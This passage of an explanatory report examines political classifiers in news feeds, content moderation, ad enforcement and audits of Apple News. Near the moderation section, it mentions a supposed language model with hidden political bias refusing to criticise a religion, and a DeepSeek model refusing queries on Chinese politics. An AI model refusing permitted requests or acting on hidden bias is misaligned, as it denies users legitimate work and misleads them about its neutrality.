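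A news app that re-ranks articles falls between the two. It shows people opposing articles they didn't ask for, but they can scroll past them. The Facebook experiment resembles this most closely, so a general backlash seems unlikely. The risk of backlash is probably higher if a curator adds posts from the other side's most combative politicians than if they add its news reports.

### Why a feed can change when attitudes don't

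The experiments also disagree about which kind of polarisation moves:

| Experiment | Change | Feelings about the other party | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Opposing messages on Twitter | Not reported | Republicans moved right |
| Levy | Offers of opposing news outlets | Slightly less negative | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from the reader's own side | No detectable change | No detectable change |
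| Liu and colleagues | Slanted video recommendations | No substantial change | No substantial change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | No detectable change | Moved right |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | Warmer | Not reported |

Part of the explanation is that many of the changes were smaller than they sound. On a typical day, people in the Facebook experiment saw about 92 posts from their own side instead of 143. But only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political. At that rate, the 51 posts removed each day included three or four political ones. The change also added about 16 posts a day from the other side, of which perhaps one was about politics and the rest might have been personal, such as holiday photos.

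The feed is also only one source of political information. Suppose somebody gets 15% of their political news from Facebook and the rest from television, websites and friends. Replacing a third of the Facebook portion changes 5% of the total. That would be unlikely to alter a party loyalty held for twenty years, especially in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when many others are trying to persuade them too.

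People can also partly undo a change to their feed. Participants in the Facebook experiment saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to react to, comment on or share the ones they did see, and slightly less likely to do so with any given opposing post. A ranking system that learns from clicks would therefore push the feed back towards the old mix.

Opinions on a current event may be easier to change than loyalties. The University of St.Gallen offers this explanation for the X results, suggesting that deeper political identities could take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Someone can form a view of a new criminal investigation from a handful of posts, but has usually known for years which party they dislike. This explanation fits the X results but not Levy's experiment, where feelings changed a little and opinions didn't. Levy's participants may have learned that the other side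 had reasons for its views without finding those reasons convincing. The largest change in his index was in how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view.

Bail and colleagues, Levy, and Nyhan and colleagues all labelled posts by their source rather than their content, which may have hidden some effects. Braghieri and colleagues showed that most of the variation in slant lies within outlets, so some "opposing" articles must have been neutral or even friendly to the reader's side. The real change in political content would therefore be smaller than the labels imply. Labelling by source also means that none of the three experiments tested what an article-level classifier could do.

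### Should a curator rank on lean or hostility?

Two posts might oppose the same tax cut. One argues that it will increase the deficit, and the other calls its supporters parasites who shouldn't be allowed to vote. A classifier of political lean labels both left. If a feed demotes left-leaning posts for a left-leaning reader, she is less likely to see the argument as well as the insult. If it adds left-leaning posts for a conservative reader, it may show her the insult and confirm what she already thought of the left.

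The experiments show that adjusting a feed by political lean is an imprecise way to reduce hostility. When Facebook cut like-minded content by a third, the share of uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%, or by about one post a day. In the X experiment, people normally saw about 17 hostile posts a day, and the extension reduced this to one or two. The definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

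Hostility therefore looks like a better label than lean for a curator who wants to reduce affective polarisation, but the two were tested under different conditions. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had feeds that were 32% political, in the months before an election, on a platform known for political argument. Re-ranking by lean might also have worked better there than it did on Facebook.

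Moving hostile posts down also removed about a third of the political posts from people's feeds, so some of the warming could have come from seeing less politics of any kind. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people became colder when their feeds contained more posts expressing partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation or biased readings of facts. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't randomly vary each type of post separately.

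A direct test would assign people on the same platform to one of four feeds: an unchanged feed, one that demotes like-minded political posts, one that demotes hostile posts, and one that demotes the same number of political posts at random. The random group matters most because it would separate the effect of less hostility from the effect of less politics.

Labelling posts as hostile also requires political judgement, because somebody has to decide which candidates are undemocratic before a post can be labelled as supporting one. A classifier could also confuse an insult with a report that quotes it, or demote an accurate warning that a politician is planning to ignore an election result. Piccardi and colleagues report that their model agreed well with human judges, and they found no sign that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to the altered feed. Neither finding shows that the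 classifier demoted posts from each side at the same rate. As with the misinformation filter in the earlier example, even a neutral rule will hide more of one party's posts if that party's supporters write hostile posts more often.

The method may also be less useful to a news app than to a social network, because most news reports don't express contempt for anybody. It could still help with opinion columns and readers' comments. Lean labels would remain useful for checking that a feed covers the stories and arguments of both sides. A curator could combine the method with lean labels by choosing a political mix first and then preferring the less hostile articles within each side. None of these experiments tested that combination in a news app.

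### Years of exposure, whole populations and other countries

The longest of these experiments lasted three months, but many people have used social media for more than a decade, and small effects could add up over that time. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that Meta's 2020 experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to American polarisation. Changing Facebook's ranking for about six weeks changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1 standard deviations.

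If a feed added 0.03 standard deviations to polarisation every six weeks and the effects never faded, it would add about 2.4 over ten years, twice the national rise, but it would add almost nothing if each effect faded before the next one arrived. We can't tell which happens from an experiment that lasts a few weeks. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between new and long-standing Facebook users, which is some evidence against a large build-up, and the Integrity Institute says there are other reasons to doubt that social media is responsible for the rise. In Levy's browsing data, the change in people's news diets shrank over the first six weeks but was still present after twelve.

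Researchers have also mostly tested changes that they hope will reduce polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be unethical. They warn that showing people more such content might raise polarisation, even though showing them less didn't lower it.

Experiments on individuals also miss the effects of changing everybody's feed. If every user saw fewer insults, insulting posts would reach a smaller audience and some politicians might change their tone, which they have no reason to do when only a few thousand users are affected. Others might learn to express the same contempt in words the classifier misses. Readers also share what they see, as Levy's participants did when they passed on posts from their new opposing outlets to friends who weren't in the experiment. A change across a whole platform could therefore have a much larger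 effect than these trials suggest, or a smaller one if writers adapt.

All the experiments took place in the United States, where the "other side" is usually one party. In a country with several parties, a curator would first have to decide which party's articles to show more often to a Green voter. She might readily accept articles from a possible coalition partner without coming to dislike the far right any less. Articles from the far right might provoke the backlash that Bail and colleagues found. A rule based on hostility would avoid that choice, because it can demote content that expresses contempt for any party.

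## Using political classifiers in content moderation and advertising

Platforms also use classifiers to decide which posts to limit or remove and which advertisements to refuse. Mistakes do more harm here than in a news feed, because an author can lose an audience, a paid campaign or an account.

### Political, partisan or against the rules

A moderation system can judge whether a post is about politics, which side it favours, or whether it breaks a rule. People often confuse these judgements, but the answers can differ, as in these invented posts:

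| Post | Political? | Lean | A threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Polls close at 8 p.m. on Thursday." | Yes | None | No |
| "The rich should pay for our hospitals." | Yes | Left | No |
| "Anyone who votes for the hospital tax should be shot." | Yes | Right | Yes |
| "I'm going to break my neighbour's legs." | No | None | Yes |

A platform only needs to know whether a post is political to reduce politics in its feeds, or whether it is a threat to enforce a ban on threats. It has no reason to consider the post's political lean in either decision, but it needs lean labels afterwards to check whether its mistakes fall mostly on one side.

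Users can rarely tell whether a platform demoted their posts for their topic or their political leaning. If a conservative's posts about an election start reaching fewer people, she may think the platform is suppressing conservatives when it is demoting all posts about elections.

### One post from score to appeal

Suppose a nurse writes, "A man at the council meeting said people who vote for the hospital tax should be shot. Nobody asked him to leave." She is reporting someone else's threat, but her post contains the words of that threat, so the platform's classifier scores it 0.74 out of 1.

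If the platform acts only on scores of 0.9 or above, the post stays up, but if the threshold is 0.7, the platform hides the post and gives the nurse a strike. Three strikes bring a week's suspension. She appeals, and two days later a reviewer notices that she was quoting somebody, restores the post and cancels the strike. If the vote on the tax has taken place in the meantime, the correction comes too late. If she hadn't appealed, the strike would have stayed on her record, and another mistake by the platform would have brought her closer to suspension.

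A lower threshold catches more real threats but also hides more posts like hers. These invented figures are for 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are threats:

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 750 | 250 | 750 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 4,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 2.6 wrongful flags for every extra threat caught. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 adds about 22 for every extra threat. The higher rate might be acceptable if a flag only sends the post to a human reviewer, but not if it suspends the author. A platform can therefore set a low threshold for review and a high one for automatic removal, provided it can pay people to read the 4,900 posts that score above 0.5.

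### Meta's limits on political posts

Facebook began testing a less political feed in February 2021, with small groups of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. Later that year it began giving less weight to predictions that a user would comment on or share a political post. In February 2024 its owner, Meta, stopped Instagram and Threads from recommending political posts by accounts a user didn't follow, unless the user changed a setting.

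The 2024 rule didn't depend on political leaning, but it could affect some accounts more than others. A famous politician could still reach millions of followers, while a little-known campaigner lost one of the main ways to find new readers.

Meta's definition of political content also included social topics, which are harder to classify than elections. Human coders in Martinez-Serra and colleagues' study disagreed most about such topics. All six language models in the study matched the coders better on political articles than on non-political ones, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, labelled far too many articles political. A feed filter with the same weakness would demote health advice and school news along with politics. But the study used news pages, not Meta's feed filter, so it can't show which topics lost reach.

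Meta reversed the policy on 7 January 2025. It said it would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, and recommend more political content to users whose behaviour suggested they wanted it. It also said it would raise the confidence threshold for removing posts, accepting more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals.

Meta still restricts political advertising. The company blocked new ads about elections, politics and social issues in the last week before the American midterms, according to *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here’s What to Know* (Greenwood, 2026).

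### How well Facebook detected political ads in 2020

Facebook requires political advertisers to confirm their identity, declare their ads as political and show who paid for them. It also looks for undeclared political ads. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) measured how well Facebook enforced this policy between July 2020 and February 2021. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers. Either the advertiser or Facebook had classed 4.2 million of these as political. Advertisers had declared 98.3% of those themselves, and Facebook had flagged the other 1.7%.

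Facebook did much worse on undeclared ads:

| | Facebook flagged it | Facebook missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | Unknown |

These figures give a precision of 45% and a recall of 22%. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* reproduces one of the wrongly flagged ads, in which a Ford dealer in Las Vegas invited people to look at its new cars.

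The precision may be lower than 45%. To estimate it, three of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 flagged American ads. They agreed that 65 were political and 166 were not, and couldn't agree on the other 69. The 45% counts all the disputed ads as correct flags. If they are excluded, precision falls to 28%. Le Pochat and colleagues also applied the American error rate to the whole world, although Facebook's performance varied greatly between countries.

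The recall is also overstated because it includes correct flags for every kind of advertiser but missed ads only for obviously political ones, such as candidates and parties. Among those political advertisers alone, Facebook caught 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9%. However, the researchers couldn't see ads that Facebook had stopped before they ran. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the election because the advertisers hadn't completed authorisation. The audit therefore covers only how Facebook dealt with ads that got past its first check.

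Many of the missed ads should have been easy to find. Facebook's rules treat every ad by a political actor as political, so it could have checked the advertiser instead of interpreting the text. It missed at most 0.17% of ads from registered American campaign organisations. Among pages that described themselves as political, 0.85% of American ads were neither declared by the advertiser nor flagged by Facebook, compared with 30% to 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia.

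These errors weakened Facebook's pause on political advertising after the 2020 American election. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the vote but ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. These pages kept their audience, unlike advertisers who obeyed the rule.

### What happened when Meta and Google stopped political ads in the EU

New European Union rules on political advertising took effect in October 2025. They restrict targeting and require platforms and advertisers to disclose who paid for a political ad and how they chose its audience. According to the campaign group Liberties, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Meta calls the requirements unworkable in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Its ban, in force since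 6 October 2025, also covers ads on social issues, but politicians and everyone else can still post about politics without paying.

The ban made wrongful flags more serious. Before October, an advertiser could usually get a borderline ad accepted by completing authorisation and declaring the ad political. Now Meta refuses the ad, so the advertiser has to reword it or appeal.

According to CJR's *Meta's Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025), Meta's system looks for trigger words and doesn't assess an ad's purpose, so a headline such as "How can we tackle climate change?" can be enough for a rejection. French outlets had ads rejected for a gardening story and an article about Notre-Dame. The marketing director of the quarterly XXI said that one flagged ad paralysed its whole account. Some outlets had spent months getting certified as political advertisers because they assumed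 this would ensure compliance with the new law, but Meta then blocked certified accounts automatically. The Catholic newspaper La Croix got its ads back after giving up its certification.

SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that Meta at first approved none of the ads from the Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf. After Faktograf adjusted its ads, Meta approved most of those about Croatian and European politics but rejected every ad for its articles on Donald Trump's threats towards Greenland. Philea (2025), an association of European foundations, forecast from Meta's documents that the company would remove most civil-society ads.

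Meta's definition of a social issue ad is part of the difficulty. Femia (2025) compares two of Meta's own examples. An ad asking "How can we address systemic racism?" counts as a social issue ad, but an ad for more than 100 new books about systemic racism and Black history does not, because it mainly sells a product. A subscription offer from a newspaper that covers racism falls between the two.

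The research organisation Political Capital examined 181 political ads that 14 candidates from Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party, placed on Facebook in January 2026. Meta removed only 19 of them, SEE Check reports. Most of the others avoided party branding and promoted surveys, local events or the candidate's personal image, so a search for trigger words would easily miss them.

Meta missed undisguised political ads in the Netherlands. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam checked about 7,000 ads by hand and found more than 500 from parties or local candidates, according to Dutch News' *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”*. Fabio Votta, one of the researchers, pointed out that accounts can identify themselves as political parties, so Meta should easily recognise them. Le Pochat and colleagues had found the same failure five years earlier. Carolan (2026) reports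 that Meta and TikTok also sold ads to candidates' official accounts before the Cypriot election in May. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that politicians' ads were still running in Ireland in September, and that Meta rejected them when notified.

None of these counts gives Meta's overall miss rate, because the researchers couldn't count the ads Meta had refused or the ones that parties never submitted. The ban seems to have removed most party advertising in at least one place, the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) reports that parties' effective spending on digital ads there fell to zero before the 2026 election. A few hundred ads mentioning the parties got through, but few people saw them.

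The ads that get through are now harder to trace. Facebook's public archive used to keep declared political ads for seven years, with details of who paid for them. An ad that passes as non-political carries no such details, so voters and journalists may never learn who paid for it.

The ban also affected parties unequally, although it applied to all of them. In the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election, the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the two largest centre parties about five times as much each. The AfD therefore had the least advertising to lose. Who Targets Me suggests that the loss of advertising probably helped shape the result in Saxony-Anhalt. That is possible, but spending figures can't show how many votes the ads would have won. AlgoSoc mentions the more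 favourable view that a well-enforced ban would reduce the advantage of rich parties.

### Why unequal penalties don't prove bias

Platforms often face accusations of political bias because they punish one side more than the other. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Pro-Trump users were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as pro-Biden users. But they had shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so a rule against misinformation would have affected them more even if Twitter had applied it neutrally.

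The gap in suspensions can also be much larger than the gap in behaviour. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who shares five false stories in a year. Supporters of party A share two on average and supporters of party B share four. If individual totals vary around those averages only by chance, about 5% of party A's supporters will be suspended, compared with 37% of party B's. Party B's supporters share twice as many false stories but are suspended about seven times as often.

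Mosleh and colleagues found that pro-Trump users had shared more links to low-quality news sites even when the sites were rated by politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or by Republicans only, instead of by experts. These alternative ratings tested whether bias in the experts' ratings could explain the result. Reason, a libertarian magazine, anticipates the objection in its discussion of the study that if liberal fact-checkers decide which sites are low-quality, conservatives will seem to share more links to them. The researchers found similar patterns in other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

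The Republican-only panel is strong evidence against the claim that liberal raters produced the result. But the ratings apply to whole sites, and a low-rated site can publish a true story. Ordinary people may also distrust a small site just because they have never heard of it.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied individual posts instead of using site ratings. They used Community Notes, which lets X's users propose corrections to posts and shows a correction only if people with different views find it helpful. Users flagged as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. This approach has a different weakness, since volunteers choose which posts to check and may pay more attention to one party's.

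Together, the two studies make it likely that much of the difference in penalties comes from a difference in behaviour, at least for misinformation in the United States. They don't show that Twitter applied its rules fairly, because a platform could face more violations from one side and also treat that side more harshly. To test for this, researchers would need to compare how Twitter treated accounts or posts that had broken the rules equally badly.

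### How a neutral rule can end up with a biased classifier

A classifier can learn political bias from moderators' past decisions. If moderators removed insults against one party's voters but left up equally nasty insults against the other party's voters, a classifier trained on those decisions will do the same.

A moderation program can be biased even if every past decision it learned from was correct. Suppose 30% of the training posts containing one party's slogan were threats, compared with 10% of those containing the other party's. The program can learn to treat the first slogan as a warning sign and give a higher threat score to a harmless post that uses it. The rule against threats is neutral and the difference in past behaviour was real, but the program now judges a person's post partly by what other users of the slogan wrote.

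A language model can moderate posts by following a written rule, without training on past moderation decisions. But if the rule bans demeaning a religion, the model has to rely on assumptions from its training to decide whether harsh criticism of the religion's teachings is demeaning. Those assumptions may be politically biased. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that a leading model responded to matched requests about left-wing and right-wing topics with clearly different engagement, emphasis and tone. A model with a hidden left-leaning bias might, for example, refuse to criticise Islam or give a "balanced" answer instead. The study examined how models write, not how they moderate, but a moderator with the same bias could remove criticism of one religion and allow similar criticism of another.

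Models from different companies also treat different subjects as sensitive. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) compares an OpenAI model with a DeepSeek model on 1,360 queries about political censorship in China. The DeepSeek model refused more of the queries about political leaders, parties, human rights and historical protests. A platform that switched from one model to the other could change which political discussions it allows without rewriting its rules, although refusing to answer a question is different from deleting a post.

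*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) describes a way to test how far political views affect moderation decisions. The researchers gave language models descriptions of people from the extremes of a two-dimensional political scale, then had the models imitate those people while classifying harmful content. Comparing the answers can show which decisions depend on a political outlook, but not which outlook a model has when none is assigned.

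Appeals are unlikely to reveal this kind of bias, because each decision may look defensible on its own. A platform could instead swap the party or group named in a set of test posts, as a buyer of a news classifier should, and count how many decisions change. It should test at the threshold it uses in practice, because a small average difference in scores can change the outcome for posts near that threshold. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.7, and naming Party A instead of Party B adds 0.05 to every score. Most decisions will stay the same, but a harmless post that scores 0.67 when it names Party B will stay up, while the same post naming Party A will score 0.72 and come down.

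## Auditing news services with political labels, and disputes over who controls the ratings

Outsiders can use political labels to check a news service that doesn't use them. They record what the service shows, label it and count how much falls under each label. The counts can become evidence in a political or legal dispute, as happened to Apple in 2026.

### How to audit a curator

An audit of this kind has four steps:

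- Sample what the service shows. The auditor chooses which pages to record, when and for how long. One account is enough for a front page that everybody sees, but a personalised feed needs many accounts with different reading histories.
- Label the sample. The labels can describe outlets or articles, and the auditor has to decide what to do with items that nobody has rated.
- Choose a comparison. A figure such as "70% left" means little until the auditor compares it with something, such as what rival services showed that day or what the service had available.
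- Change each of these choices and count again. A result that holds up probably describes the service, while one that disappears may only reflect the auditor's choices.

### Counting Apple's top stories

Apple News comes preinstalled on iPhones, and Apple's editors pick its Top Stories. The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that campaigns against left-wing bias in the media, recorded the app's top 20 stories every morning in January 2026 and labelled each with AllSides' rating of its outlet. According to Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*, 440 of the 620 stories came from outlets on the left, 180 from centre outlets and none from the right. In the MRC's twelve-month count, reported in Moon (2026), *60 to 1*, 4,832 of the 6,849 stories from rated outlets came from the left and 81 from the right, so the other 1,936 must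 have come from the centre.

People assign AllSides' ratings, and each rating covers a whole outlet, so no software judged these stories. Automated labels would raise the same questions about the sample and the comparison, and could give a very different count. A program that judged each article by its text might label many plain reports from the Washington Post "centre". A program prone to centre collapse might find almost no tilt.

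AllSides had already done its own audit, *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025), which covered 166 stories, collected at 10 a.m. each day from 6 to 19 October 2025. Half came from outlets on the left, 23% from the centre, 2% from the right and 24% from outlets that AllSides hadn't rated. If unrated outlets were left out, as they are in the MRC's percentages, the left's share would be about 66%, close to the MRC's 71%.

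AllSides took no part in the MRC's study, but Julie Mastrine, who directs AllSides' bias ratings, told a reporter that she was "not surprised at all" by the January count and that people who rely on such services "are not getting a balanced view".

### What happens if the ratings change

The Associated Press (AP) is a good test case because Apple features it often and raters disagree about it. AllSides' *AP’s Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) reports that AP's score moved from −3.02 to −2.93 in May, just enough to change its rating from Left to Lean Left. All six reviewers thought AP leaned left, but the two from the left put it nearer the centre than the other four did. AllSides' scale ends at −6, so AP is about halfway from the centre to the left-hand end. Ad Fontes Media's *AP* gives it −2.59 on a scale that ends at −42, and calls it "Middle".

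The change in May made no difference to the MRC's count, because the MRC groups Left and Lean Left together. If it had used Ad Fontes' rating instead, all 54 of January's AP stories would have moved to the centre.

Two other sources in the January count are doubtful: The Athletic, a sports site owned by the New York Times, with 30 stories, and Apple itself, with 27 items, mostly links to its daily podcast. NewsBusters' *99 to 3* (2026), the MRC's report on April, lists both as left-leaning, but AllSides left The Athletic unrated in its own audit. Apple's label is circular because AllSides' *News Aggregator Bias Chart* rates Apple News Lean Left based on the outlets Apple's editors choose. The MRC is therefore using an earlier finding of a tilt to enlarge the new one.

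Reclassifying The Wall Street Journal, which supplied 54 stories in January, could also change the count. Tani (2026), in *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, objects that the MRC treated the Journal as centrist although its opinion pages lean right. The table shows the count as these changes are made one after another, assuming that the MRC counted The Athletic and Apple as left-leaning in January too.

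| January count | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the MRC published it | 440 (71%) | 180 (29%) | 0 |
| With AP as centre | 386 (62%) | 234 (38%) | 0 |
| Also without The Athletic and Apple's own items | 329 (58%) | 234 (42%) | 0 |
| Also with the Journal as right | 329 (58%) | 180 (32%) | 54 (10%) |

Every row has far more stories from the left than from the right. Even the last row has six from the left for each one from the right, and it probably makes Apple look more balanced than it is, because the Journal headlines in AllSides' audit look like ordinary news and features rather than editorials.

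The 60 to 1 ratio in Moon's title is much less stable, because it depends on very few right-leaning stories. The Journal supplied about 9% of the rated stories in both January and April. If its share was the same all year, counting the Journal as right-leaning would cut the ratio to about 7 to 1.

The sample has a weakness whichever ratings are used. AppleInsider, a site that covers Apple, objects that a single morning check could miss Fox News stories that Apple features later in the day. AllSides also collected its sample in the morning, so its audit doesn't answer the objection. Checking several times a day, as the Penn team does with newspaper homepages, would answer it.

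Tani also objects that each user sees a different version of Apple News. Much of the app does vary by user, but AllSides says Apple doesn't personalise Top Stories.

### What Apple's editors had to choose from

Apple's editors can only feature stories that publishers supply, and AppleInsider says that centre and left-leaning outlets use Apple News more than right-leaning ones do. It also points out that the MRC looked for stories from Breitbart, which doesn't publish on the service. But Apple says its 3,000 publications include Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner, and Tani adds National Review and The Daily Wire, so the editors did have right-leaning stories available in January.

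Suppose that only 1% of the available stories came from the right. If the editors had picked 620 stories at random, the chance of getting none from the right would have been

0.99⁶²⁰ = 0.002

or about one in 500. Editors don't pick at random, of course, so the calculation only shows that something about these outlets or their stories counted against them. The editors may dislike conservative outlets. They may also prefer outlets with more reporters, or follow stories that those outlets cover less. To find out, an auditor would need a list of everything available in the app each morning.

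Google News's selection was also lopsided, though less so than Apple's. Moon reports that it featured 4,283 stories from the left and 239 from the right over the same year, or 18 to 1. AllSides' *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026) describes RealClearPolitics as balanced, with 32% of its articles from the left and 35% from the right, so a service can find enough right-leaning articles to offer an even mix.

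### How many of the stories were political?

Many top stories are not obviously political. Weinzierl and Mastrine list all 82 headlines they found in Top Stories, including some about Nobel prizes, storms and college football. Going by the headlines alone, 41 were clearly about politics, government or war. Of those, 24 came from outlets on the left, 15 from the centre, two from unrated outlets and none from the right. Leaving out the non-political stories hardly changes the result.

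The MRC's April report includes a separate count of stories about the Iran war and immigration. Apple featured 164 of these from rated outlets, 99 from left-rated outlets and three from right-rated ones. The MRC presents this as evidence that Apple was pushing one side's view of the month's biggest issues. But left-rated outlets supplied 60% of these stories, compared with 70% of all rated stories in April, so the tilt was slightly weaker on these subjects than overall.

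An outlet's rating is also a poor guide to the argument in a particular story. One of the two Fox News stories in the Iran count was about the Pope's Easter message. The MRC says both stories put Donald Trump's war in a negative light, which is hard to tell from the headline of the Easter story. An auditor who wants to know whether readers saw conservative arguments has to read the articles.

### What mix would be fair?

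Weinzierl and Mastrine leave open whether Apple should show a wider range of views, calling it a philosophical or ethical question. AllSides is less cautious in its chart of news services, where it treats equal shares of left, centre and right as the standard. It ranks itself as the most balanced because its articles are 33% left, 33% centre and 34% right. AllSides also sells bias audits to news companies, so it has a commercial interest in being seen as the model of balance.

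Apple featured no right-leaning stories in January. An equal split between left, centre and right would have required about 207, and matching what publishers supplied would have required 62 if a tenth of that supply came from the right. A standard based on quality or evidence could in principle justify featuring none, but Apple would have to show that its right-leaning publishers produced nothing good enough all month. Apple says its editors vet these stories for quality and accuracy, but according to AppleInsider it hasn't explained how they choose them.

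There is therefore good evidence that Apple's morning selection favours left-leaning outlets, but much less about why. AllSides says its audit didn't investigate whether the tilt was intentional.

### The FTC's letter and Apple's reply

On 11 February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. He asked Cook to check that the choice of articles in Apple's news app was consistent with the company's terms of service and, if it wasn't, to "take corrective action swiftly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026).

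The FTC lists three ways in which favouring one political side might break the law. It could contradict the service's own terms. It could go against what consumers reasonably expect, if the company doesn't disclose it. Or it could cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits.

The letter's evidence was thin. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that Ferguson cited only a New York Post article and an MRC report. Tani adds that Apple's terms don't promise any particular result. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), argues that even if the FTC proved bias, it would be irrelevant, because the agency has no authority over the speech Apple chooses to curate. Truth on the Market's *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling* (2026) also finds the FTC's theory unconvincing.

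In Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026), Ferguson answers that the FTC is not the "speech police" but can protect consumers from misleading claims and omissions. David Bozell, the MRC's president, says Apple presents its app as a neutral news platform.

If Apple had advertised equal space for both sides, the MRC's count would be good evidence that it broke its promise. The count is weaker evidence that Apple failed to meet a general expectation of balance, because readers disagree about what balance means. A regulator who enforced one definition would be choosing the political mix of a private news service.

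Apple told reporters that the app offers a wide range of publications and that users can choose which ones to follow or block. The MRC tested this by trying to block the Wall Street Journal, and the app displayed a warning that stories "selected by the Apple News editors" would still appear. The MRC is right that Apple's reply does not address its complaint, which was about the stories the editors select. Apple said nothing publicly about the pressure from the Trump administration, according to Tani.

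Within two days of the letter, Apple featured its first story from a right-leaning outlet in about 100 days, a Fox News report on the death of the actor James Van Der Beek. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026) counts eight stories from right-leaning outlets in February, out of 530 from rated outlets. The eight included reports on colon cancer and a delayed NASA launch. The timing suggests that Apple was responding to the letter, though eight stories are too few to be sure. Stories like these also show that a service could easily improve its count without featuring any conservative arguments.

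*MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (Cornelio, 2026) reports that Bozell sent Ferguson a four-page letter on 30 November urging him to investigate further. AppleInsider replies in *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) that the MRC's own research methods create the problem it complains about. That goes too far, because AllSides found much the same tilt in a sample it collected itself. But both audits used AllSides' ratings and checked the app only in the morning, so they aren't fully independent.

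### NewsGuard and the advertising orders

While the FTC was pressing Apple over one set of ratings, it was also fighting NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and whose browser shields had little average effect in the 2020 trial. Advertising agencies can use such ratings to decide where not to place their clients' advertisements, so a low rating can cost a publisher money even if no reader sees it.

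In September 2025 the FTC approved the final terms for Omnicom, an advertising group, to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The FTC had alleged that agencies coordinated their decisions not to advertise on certain sites. Its order stops Omnicom from denying advertising to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly asks it to. The order also appoints a monitor to check that Omnicom complies.

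The order's effect on NewsGuard depends on whether a reliability rating counts as a judgement of viewpoint. If it does, an agency that uses NewsGuard's ratings for all its clients could be breaking the order.

NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission* (Abufarha, 2026) summarises the complaint, in which NewsGuard alleges that the FTC demanded extensive internal documents under the guise of antitrust and merger review, and pushed for limits on how others use its ratings. NewsGuard argues that these actions violate the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which restricts government searches. It asked the court to block the demand for records and the Omnicom condition. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) sides with NewsGuard and traces the dispute to a conservative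 broadcaster's anger about its score.

In April the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states took action against what the agency called collusion between the country's largest advertising agencies, and three agencies settled. The FTC has since withdrawn its demand for NewsGuard's records, but NewsGuard is still challenging the Omnicom condition in court. Its lawyer argued the case before federal appeal judges on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had done to the company. Harm may be hard to prove, because the order binds Omnicom, not NewsGuard, and a client that stops buying the ratings could have other reasons.

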